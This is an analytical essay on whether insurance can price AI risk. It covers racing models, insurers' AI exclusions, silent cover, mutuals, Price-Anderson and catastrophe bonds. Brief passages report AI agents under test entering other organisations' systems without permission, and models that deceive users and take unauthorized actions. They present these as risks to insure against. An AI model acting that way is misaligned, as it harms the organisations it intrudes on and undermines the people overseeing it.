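If AI is dangerous, a premium that reflects the danger should sometimes make companies wait. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model now instead of testing it for another six months. The tests would reduce the expected harm to other people from $500 million to $100 million. If the developer is liable for all the harm and fully insured at an accurate price, waiting cuts its premium by $400 million, so it waits. If the tests would reduce the expected harm only from $150 million to $50 million, waiting cuts the premium by $100 million, so it releases the model now.

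Insurance premiums can reflect the risks of AI accurately whether progress is fast or slow. Progress will be fast only if those risks turn out to be small or cheap to fix, so a supporter of insurance who promises speed in every case is assuming that they will.

Kvist partly answers this when he remarks that hospitals and banks already guess at the risk. If their guesses are too pessimistic, an accurate premium will reassure them and speed adoption. But if frontier developers are too optimistic, as Trout suspects many AI companies are, an accurate premium will slow them down. The same insurance market could therefore speed up the spread of customer-service agents and delay the training of the most powerful models. A premium can also needlessly slow down a safe product when most of it covers the insurer's capital costs.

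### When competition overrides the incentive

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier developers during a dangerous "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A company that uses more reaches the end of the period sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys what all three would have earned.

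Gan works out how much safer a month's delay must make the world before a company will accept it. Danger here is the cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe and is close to the probability when the risk is small. A racing company accepts the delay only if it reduces this hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future earnings, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the threshold is about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three companies, none would fall behind by waiting, and the threshold would be *r*, or 0.25%. A delay that reduced the hazard by 5% would then be well worth accepting, but racing companies would refuse it.

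| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for the race are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how competition changes the companies' choices if the danger is that large, but it can't show how dangerous the real race is.

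Gan does not model insurance, but the middle row of the table approximates the effect of an ideal premium. Normally each of the three companies counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the rest falls on its rivals. A premium that charged for the other two-thirds would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33% by slowing all three companies down. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that the takeoff would last about twice as long. The risk would remain far above 6%, because each company would still gain from beating the others. A premium that also charged for harm to the public would slow them further.

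Insurers might instead reward safety spending and ignore the pace of research. Gan considers what happens if every company has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%. The companies respond by putting all the rest into research, which shortens the takeoff to about 16 months by the same formula. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, so development in this case is both faster and safer.

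The model leaves out what companies earn from customers during the race, so it can't test whether safer products sell better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a clue about what extra sales might do. In its model, companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work, divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because companies can put more into both speed and safety (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). Above a critical number of competitors, extra resources increase the risk.

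Above that number, companies also keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that drops out would suffer in a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, because a loss that strikes everyone cancels out when a company compares leading with following. A premium would not cancel out if only the companies that raced paid it, as in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to release. But to deter racing, the premium would have to outweigh the prize, and companies would have to be unable to avoid it by going uninsured.

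A developer can also choose to delay a release without pressure from insurance premiums. If its own tests show that a new model often deceives users and takes unauthorized actions, the developer might hold it back for commercial reasons alone, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Such a decision would delay a release but would not necessarily slow research, because the developer could keep training more capable models internally.

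## What exclusions and low limits say about AI risk

Kvist's argument depends on insurers quoting a price for AI risk. In 2025 and 2026, many insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risk from their policies, and those that sold AI cover set low coverage limits. Most of the AI risk that insurers carried was probably in policies that don't mention AI, so it had no separate price.

### What a refusal can mean

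Outsiders can see from a premium what an insurer charges to cover a risk. If the insurer refuses to sell, they learn at most that it wanted more than the buyer would pay. Sometimes they can't conclude even that, because the insurer never worked out a price.

Suppose four vendors each want $10 million of cover and would pay up to $1 million a year for it. As in the earlier examples, the insurer's expenses are 25% of the premium. The insurer has a different worry about each vendor.

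| The insurer's worry | Expected insured loss | Charge for capital and uncertainty | Lowest acceptable premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent often causes harm | $800,000 | $20,000 | $1.09 million |
| Nobody has tested the agent | $200,000 | $620,000 | $1.09 million |
| One fault would hit all the insurer's customers | $20,000 | $800,000 | $1.09 million |
| A pending court case could multiply damages | $500,000 | $320,000 | $1.09 million |

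None of the four vendors gets cover, and the refusals look identical to an outsider. But the agent that often causes harm has forty times the expected losses of the agent that shares a fault with others. Each vendor would need to know why it was refused before it could respond sensibly, as it would with an unexplained rise in its premium.

Refusals can also spread from one insurer to the next. If most insurers stop covering AI, the vendors they turn away will go to those that still do, and the riskiest vendors will try hardest to get cover. An insurer with no opinion about AI may then exclude it for fear of attracting its rivals' worst customers. So if sixty insurers exclude AI, some of them may be reacting to the other exclusions rather than judging for themselves that AI is dangerous.

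### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. It introduced templates for excluding generative AI in 2025. According to CSIS, the exclusion for commercial general liability, the basic policy against claims for injury and damage, took effect on 1 January 2026. It is optional, and Rosanes notes that it lets insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (harms such as libel) that arise from generative AI.

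More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS, citing an April article in The Information, reports that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. This approval rate is poor evidence of danger, because regulators mostly check that insurers are solvent and treat customers fairly, and don't generally decide which risks insurers must cover. We would need the approval rate for ordinary wording changes to judge whether 80% is high. We also can't learn much from the figure about surplus lines insurers, which are largely free to write their own exclusions.

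Some insurers may never use the permission they obtained. AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" in its filing and predicted more claims, but it says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording, which would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That clause would remove AI cover from both a hospital whose agent recommends drug doses and a bakery whose software drafts invoices, so it doesn't show which of them is taking the greater risk.

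Buyers can also lose cover without noticing. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through definitions, application questions or revised standard forms instead of a conspicuous AI exclusion. Other insurers cover AI claims but cap the payout, so a company with a $10 million policy might have only $500,000 of cover for an AI claim.

CSIS illustrates the retreat with a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight kinds of corporate insurance. It shows 90 of the 112 combinations, about 80%, as excluded. This percentage makes the gap look larger than it is. If each risk were fully covered by exactly one kind of policy, 98 combinations would be exclusions, yet a company that bought all eight policies would be covered for every risk in the table. More worrying, some of the risks are not covered by any of the policies.

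### Silent cover and the 90% figure

AIUC's July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. Most of it is in cyber insurance, general liability, policies that protect company directors against lawsuits, and policies that pay when a technology vendor's product fails a client.

The report credits the figure to another source and gives no calculation with it. It also quotes a remark that portfolio managers likely "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks", so any such percentage must rest largely on estimates. AIUC sells explicit AI cover and benefits if companies worry about silent AI cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* mentions that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the report's co-authors, which may make the figure seem more authoritative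 than it is. The report warns that its listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

Most of the exposure may still be silent, because the specialist market is small. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

An insurer that charges nothing extra for AI may have considered the risk and found it small, or may never have considered it, so the lack of a surcharge is as hard to interpret as a refusal to cover AI. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters who responded thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts this with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different questions, and a company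 can manage its chatbots adequately without having a mature policy on agents. Underwriters may also have chosen to insure the more careful companies, which the report acknowledges but doubts is the whole explanation for the gap.

Silent cover also leaves customers uncertain. A company may discover a gap in its cover only when it makes a claim, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) points out.

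The silent share can fall because insurers exclude AI risk, which leaves businesses with less protection. Suppose insurers carry $100 million of AI risk, of which $90 million is silent and $10 million is explicit. If exclusions remove $80 million of the silent cover, the silent share falls from 90% to 50%. Insurers would then have priced a larger share of the risk they still carry, but nobody would have bought a new policy, and businesses would have lost four-fifths of their protection.

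### Low limits and missing prices

Companies can buy only modest amounts of explicit AI cover. CSIS reports that Armilla AI offers limits of up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. A single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in older kinds of insurance, such as property.

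OpenAI's limit is six times AIUC's maximum, but this doesn't mean insurers consider OpenAI safer than AIUC's customers. A large buyer with a large broker can approach more insurers, each of which can cover part of the total. Specialists have less capital behind them, so they might offer low limits even for a risk they understood well. Kevin Kalinich of Aon attributed the shortage of cover for frontier developers to a lack of capacity, meaning the money insurers are willing to commit to the risk.

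Outsiders need to know the premium to learn more from a limit. If a customer pays $500,000 a year for $50 million of cover, the insurer presumably thinks the yearly chance of losing the whole amount is below 1%. If the customer pays $5 million, the insurer's estimate could be almost 10%. CSIS lists the specialists' limits but not their premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that regulators and Lloyd's could have insurers report the number of AI policies sold, the premiums collected and their loss ratios. These figures would show whether AI cover was becoming more expensive overall, but not which developers paid more.

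A policy's terms can be more informative than its limit. In October 2024 the insurer AXA XL added generative AI to one of its cyber policies, covering risks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that trains a model. The addition covers companies that develop or deploy their own models but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. CSIS suggests this is because an underwriter can inspect the training data and tests of a company that controls its model. The restriction probably reflects what the insurer can check rather than how dangerous the product is, since a company that builds its own model isn't obviously safer than one whose staff use a chatbot.

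### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The filing discloses that the company's insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm.

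Insurers may understand the risk but lack capacity, meaning they have too little money to cover it. They may also have enough money but lack the expertise to decide what to charge. An investor can't tell from the warning which problem would matter more, or how likely a catastrophe is.

Shareholders can also sue over a danger that a prospectus left out, so companies tend to list whatever might go wrong. Investors would learn more from this warning if other frontier developers' prospectuses differed from it in ways that matched the companies' safety records. If they all used similar language, investors would learn something about the industry but not which company was safer.

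The filing also describes costs that insurance has not removed. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a maximum, and confirms that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These costs give Anthropic a financial reason to be careful, separate from premiums. The filing also reports that insurance for Anthropic's directors is becoming more expensive, but companies usually pay more for this cover when they go public, because they gain many new shareholders who could sue. The increase is therefore weak evidence that insurers think Anthropic's AI has become more dangerous.

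Everyone can read the prospectus and knows that others can too, which is an advantage over most premiums. The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called its warning "a signal", as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*. The warning could make it common knowledge that Anthropic's insurance cover may be too small, but it is a sentence in a legal document, and no one set a price.

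### Models that underwriters cannot test

In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re offered one explanation for insurers' caution. Its analysis, quoted by CSIS, found that they were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Gallagher Re reached this conclusion by asking what an underwriter can find out about a model. One source is public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Intelligent Insurer's *Restricted AI models may force insurers to price uncertainty, warns Gallagher Re* (2026) explains that these tests measure performance under controlled conditions, not how models fail in real use. Many are also saturated, meaning the best models all score too close to the top for the test to separate them. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* adds that benchmarks are not designed to capture correlated failures,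 which worry insurers most.

Independent tests could fill some of these gaps, but Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a vetted group of partners. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) describes Mythos as a new category of model, more restricted than models that customers can use but not download. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wanted more evaluators to have access.

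This argument is about what insurers know, and it doesn't measure how much of any premium is a charge for uncertainty. Gallagher Re's spokesman, Pocock, was more tentative than the phrase in CSIS. Reinsurance News quotes him as saying that insurers "could end up loading for uncertainty rather than reflecting actual risk".

Such a charge could make prices misleading. Suppose insurers have tested one model thoroughly and know that it has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $50 million loss. If we ignore the cost of capital, the premium is the expected loss of $500,000 divided by 0.75, or about $670,000. A restricted model has only a 0.5% yearly chance of causing the same loss, but insurers can't rule out a chance as high as 4%, so they charge as if it were 4%. Its premium is about $2.7 million, four times that of the first model, even though it is half as likely to cause the loss.

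The charge would at least give the developer of the restricted model a reason to let evaluators test it. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model was so good at finding security flaws that it could help attackers, so a high premium could penalise a developer for taking a precaution. The developer could avoid this by giving a few evaluators confidential access, which would let insurers learn about the model without the developer releasing it to the public.

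### After the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered other organisations' systems without permission. If insurance prices respond to safety news, cover should have become more expensive or harder to get afterwards, especially for the developers whose agents did this.

CSIS describes exclusion as the market's reaction so far, but its main example came before the disclosures. Verisk's ISO confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in the first of these incidents. Insurers may have foreseen trouble, but more probably ISO was extending to agents what it had already done for generative AI. Either way, a standard exclusion would treat OpenAI's agents the same as those of a developer with a perfect record.

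The CSIS account of the aftermath discusses exclusions and unclear wording but not new premiums or limits for particular developers. These may not have appeared yet, because insurers usually fix a premium for a year. The best evidence would be insurers' quotes to several developers for identical cover before and after the disclosures, adjusted for changes in the developers' size.

The incidents did reveal how unclear existing policies are. About 700 corporate security chiefs contributed to advice that companies check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does. Companies could ask for better wording whether or not their premiums changed.

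Even if insurers paid for such a break-in, the victim's premium might rise instead of the developer's. Suppose an agent does $5 million of damage to a company that has cyber insurance. The insurer pays the claim and raises the victim's premium at the next renewal. The developer's premium stays the same unless the insurer sues the developer to recover the money. Near misses have even less effect on prices, because they produce no claims. CSIS says that none of the summer's incidents caused substantial harm, so an insurer that relied on claims could have ignored them.

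Before the disclosures began, insurers also disagreed about how much AI had changed cyber attacks. Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer Everest, said in June that "we are in the same arms race we were before AI", according to Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026). Simon Hughes of the cyber insurer Cowbell said that Mythos could find flaws on a scale "beyond what anyone is capable of defending against". If both companies published prices for the same cover, outsiders could see how much they disagreed, but a standard exclusion hides the disagreement.

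### Whether withdrawal is a warning or a failure

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls exclusions "a healthy market correction", partly because they reduce moral hazard. In the earlier example, a $30,000 safeguard prevents $40,000 of losses a year. A vendor whose general policy covers its agent's mistakes at no extra charge has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Once the insurer excludes AI, buying it saves the vendor $10,000. An exclusion can therefore do more for safety than a premium that ignores safeguards, if the vendor notices the exclusion and could afford to pay for the losses. If the vendor is judgment-proof, the exclusion mainly deprives its victims of compensation.

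Exclusions may also be necessary before AI risk can have its own price. Few companies will pay $30,000 for a specialist policy while their general policy includes the same cover at no extra charge. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who advises insurers on AI exclusions, said in press reporting quoted by CSIS that insurers had excluded cyber losses to create a separate product and were now doing the same with AI. Some have started to sell AI cover, including the specialist insurer CFC, which added it explicitly to seven of its product lines in June 2026. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and AI insurers have to cover a technology that changes faster.

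The case against withdrawal is that it stops the process Kvist is counting on. An insurer with no AI claims to pay has little reason to fund standards or reward careful vendors, and it collects no data that would help it return to the market.

Exclusions can spread while each use of AI is becoming safer. AIUC estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the number of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use would have fallen by about 80% over the two years, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Insurers still had reason to worry, because the total number of incidents had roughly quadrupled and the worst losses seemed to be growing. But a company could easily have been wrong to take its new exclusion as a sign that its chatbot had become more dangerous.

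Insurers' withdrawal from covering ordinary AI errors, such as a customer-service agent's mistakes, looks more like a stage in the market's development than a market failure. Vendors can already buy some explicit cover for these errors, and insurers can test the products. The evidence of market failure is stronger for frontier developers. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, and no specialist insurer sells nearly enough cover for a much larger accident.

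Regulators could, with little effort, make exclusions more informative by asking every insurer that files one whether its main reason is expected claims, missing data, shared models or unsettled law, and publishing the answers. Some insurers would probably reply vaguely, because a frank answer could help a competitor or be used in a lawsuit against one of their customers.

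## Pricing AI catastrophes that exceed insurers' capital

A $2 billion AI accident would cost more than most insurers would risk on one customer, but several insurers could cover it together. A $1 trillion accident would cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect a claim. Lawyers, economists and AIUC staff have proposed ways to make developers face the cost of these risks in advance. Many of these schemes price only the smaller losses, and some that cover larger ones set no price until after the disaster.

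### Compulsory cover for frontier developers

Frontier developers can go without insurance, so Trout proposes a law requiring them to buy it. The law would apply to only a few companies and cover only certain catastrophes, but each company would need a policy limit of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude harms they usually leave out, such as failures of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. Developers could not use captives, and their insurers would need a high financial strength rating.

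Trout compares this plan with a law that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of general AI cover. Under that law, competing insurers would mostly wait for claims before pricing the risk accurately, and they would exclude catastrophes if they could. The richest developers would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they own, which have little reason to question their owners' optimism.

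The cover in Trout's plan would be expensive. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Probably nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. For comparison, the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one nuclear reactor at about $1.1 million for $500 million of liability cover, or about 0.2% of the limit. Much of the AI premium would pay for capital and uncertainty, so the gap does not show that insurers think an AI catastrophe is thirty times as likely as a nuclear one.

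A law requiring insurance that nobody sells could halt AI development, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If developers failed to agree, regulators would make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects a mutual to charge less, because it returns its surplus to its members.

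### An insurer owned by rivals

Dattani joined Trout and Kvist in proposing a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of expert investigations into what went wrong. Because a mutual's members would have their own money at stake, they would have reason to enforce standards, review one another's incidents and pay jointly for safety research.

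Suppose five developers form a mutual that insures each for $2 billion and splits every loss equally among them. If one causes a $2 billion accident, each pays $400 million. The other four lose a total of $1.6 billion, so they have good reason to inspect the fifth before an accident happens. But the fifth pays only $400 million for an accident that would have cost it $2 billion without insurance, so the inspections have to outweigh this moral hazard.

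Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. Reactor owners have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body. Trout recounts that when one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and got two top executives fired. However, American power companies at the time mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. A frontier AI developer that reports a near miss may reveal to its closest rivals how its next model works. An AI mutual's staff could keep such reports confidential, but its members would then know less about the risks they were sharing.

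A mutual or a joint underwriting association would probably have no competitors, so it could pay for thorough tests without a rival reading its quote and undercutting it. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. But without rival quotes, a wrong price could go unnoticed, and the members of a mutual might all be happy with premiums that were too low. Regulators could partly check the price by requiring the mutual to buy some of its cover from outside reinsurers and publish what it paid.

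Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A monopoly insurer could therefore reduce its claims by keeping the whole industry's standards low, as Trout acknowledges. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on negligence, would remove that incentive.

The public would not see the mutual's premiums unless the law required disclosure. Members might see one another's premiums, which could be enough for decisions about when to release a model, since the members are the companies that need to coordinate. But discounts on $2 billion of cover would be small compared with the largest risks. In the earlier example of a $300 million safeguard, that much cover raised the safeguard's value to the developer by only $10 million a year. So the mutual would have to rely mainly on inspections and on its power to withdraw a policy that the law requires.

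### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

In "Underwriting Superintelligence", AIUC's founders use nuclear power as a precedent for insuring catastrophes. They credit private insurance with covering $16 billion of nuclear liability and paying for the whole Three Mile Island cleanup. Total liability coverage is roughly $16 billion, but insurers would pay only about 3% of it.

The system comes from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to limit the nuclear industry's liability and guarantee some compensation for victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the law divides the cost of an accident that harms the public.

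| Damage from one accident | Who pays | Price before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| The first $500 million | Insurers, through a single pool | About $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor |
| The next $15.8 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $165.9 million per reactor | None |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | None |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. They can spread this over several years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

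The founders' description has some basis in law. The statute, which OpenJurist reproduces, calls the owners' layer "private liability insurance" with premiums deferred until after an accident. But deferred premiums don't provide a price beforehand. Owners also owe the same amount per reactor, however safe their plants are. The arrangement still gives them a reason to watch one another, as a mutual would. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which frontier companies would share the damages that the responsible company could not pay.

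Under Price-Anderson, accident damage above a liability limit has no price and no guaranteed payer. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Congress would decide whether to compensate victims for the rest. Critics call the limit a subsidy because it lets reactor owners escape part of the cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that victims can count on the money below the limit and may get it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

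### Who paid for Three Mile Island

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, liability insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC. Within days they were advancing living expenses to families who had evacuated, and some families returned what they had not spent. No American nuclear accident has ever exceeded the insurers' layer of coverage.

Cleaning up the reactor was a separate and far larger expense. In 1981 GAO estimated it at about $1.03 billion and expected that $570 million of that would still have no source of funding at the end of the year. It also found that insurance had paid nearly all the cleanup costs up to that point, so the founders' claim was almost true for the first two years. The commercial pool's $300 million, less than a third of the estimated total, then ran out.

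The owner could not easily pay the rest. GAO's *Greater Commitment Needed To Solve Continuing Problems at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes the owner as on the brink of insolvency. GAO's *Views on S. 1606 and Status of Cleanup Effort* supports a plan for other power companies to share the cost, and says that charging customers might be the only reasonable alternative. *Three Mile Island-2*, by the local campaign group TMIA, puts the cost of removing the fuel at $1 billion and says that customers, taxpayers and the nuclear industry paid it. TMIA is hardly neutral, but GAO's figures also show that insurance did not cover the full cost.

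The aftermath is a better argument for compulsory insurance. The NRC began to require property insurance because it worried that other owners might not be able to afford a cleanup. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is the only insurer that provides this coverage.

### Governments as insurers

Governments can pay for losses that would bankrupt the insurance industry. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the most extreme ones.

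The United States has had a federal backstop for terrorism insurance since 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of any claims themselves (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). If an attack does enough damage, the government pays most of the rest. For attacks below a certain size, the Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums. Like the shared payments under Price-Anderson, these surcharges are collected only after a disaster, so they don't put a price on the risk in advance.

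The terrorism program does produce a different kind of information, because each year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario involving nuclear plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues want a similar exercise for AI and note that the whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

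These exercises could help insurers notice risks they would otherwise overlook. But the scenario assumes the disaster happens and insurers estimate only the damage, while a premium also depends on how likely the disaster is. A $240 billion loss has an expected cost of $24 million a year if the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, and $2.4 billion if it is 1 in 100. The Treasury also receives only combined, anonymous answers, so outsiders can't see which insurers disagree.

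### A fee for each training run

An earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposed that the government insure developers directly and charge them in advance. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, measured by computing power and adjusted for more efficient methods. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are in a regular survey. If the agency valued a disaster at $10 trillion and the experts put its probability at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million.

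Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. To counter this, Trout proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method in which respondents give their own view and predict how others will answer. They earn more for answers that prove more common than predicted. If 30% of experts say a disaster is likely but the average prediction was 20%, those who said it was likely get a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so an honest expert should expect that opinion to be more common than others predict.

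A developer could still lose more from a higher fee than it gained from an honest answer. Trout would therefore make the payments very large, or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Most respondents would be independent experts. The method also needs defenses, such as heavy fines and rewards for whistleblowers, against developers who agree on their answers beforehand.

Even if every expert answers honestly, they may be wrong. Insurers eventually learn something from their claims, but nobody could use claims to correct a survey about extinction. The fee would also depend heavily on the agency's estimate of the damage, which is partly a moral judgement when the damage includes everyone's death.

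The fee's great advantage is that it could put a price on extinction while people could still respond to it. A published fee schedule would let developers, officials and the public see that price. Whether the fee rewarded safety would depend on the survey's questions. Trout criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's power output, so the owner could reduce them only by building a smaller plant. If the survey asked only about computing power, careful and careless developers would pay the same for equally large training runs.

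Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, using a formula that rewards projects with many backers. In the standard version, the government adds enough to make a project's total equal to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project gets $5 million if one developer gives $5 million, but $25 million if five developers give $1 million each, with the government paying the other $20 million. This would help pay for research that benefits every developer but that none wants to fund alone, as long as the developers didn't arrange contributions just to collect the public money.

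### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond transfers risk from an insurer or other company to investors. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of protection against a large hurricane. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe government debt. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, the insurer takes the $100 million and the investors lose it. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

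If the trigger has a 1% chance of happening each year, the investors' expected loss is $1 million a year. They might demand $4 million a year from the insurer, on top of the interest on the government debt. This $4 million is the spread, which here is 4% of the investment, or four times the expected loss. The insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay, because they have already handed over the money.

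Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose bonds of this kind for frontier developers. In the full essay, published by AI Frontiers, they guess that AI disasters would cost investors an average of 2% of their investment each year. They think investors would want that 2% plus four to six times as much again, or 10% to 14% a year in total. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of protection.

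That is at most a quarter of what Trout would require from a single developer. Reti and Weil expect legal requirements and growing confidence could raise the total to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Investors held a little over $50 billion of catastrophe bonds of all kinds in 2025, so even a market of that size devoted entirely to AI could not cover a $100 billion accident.

The bonds' price would be much more visible than an ordinary premium, and investors could trade the bonds whenever news changed their view of the risk. But people couldn't work out the risk from the price alone. Under Reti and Weil's formula, a payment of 12% could mean an expected loss of 4% plus an extra charge of twice that, or an expected loss of 2% plus an extra charge of five times that. AI bonds might carry a large extra charge because an AI disaster would probably also lower AI companies' share prices,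 so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at once.

Two developers would be easier to compare if their bonds had identical terms. Reti and Weil want each developer's payment to include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. Careful developers would pay less, but the people who compile the index would set that part of the price. Investors would then rely on the index much as they relied on rating agencies before 2008, although they would have good reason to challenge it if it looked wrong.

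The event that triggers a bond's payout is difficult to define. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, payment may take years. A trigger based on something measurable that an AI system does, such as acquiring more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the bond might pay when nobody had suffered harm. Using total losses from AI across the industry avoids arguments about who was responsible, but makes a careful developer's bond depend on its rivals' accidents. Reti and Weil suggest combining the methods, for example by setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability.

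Reti and Weil also argue that investors' refusal to buy the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But investors could also refuse because the trigger was vague or they didn't trust the index. A commenter on the essay at AI Frontiers raised a more basic objection, that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurements or industry to trigger a payment.

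### Share prices and the Challenger accident

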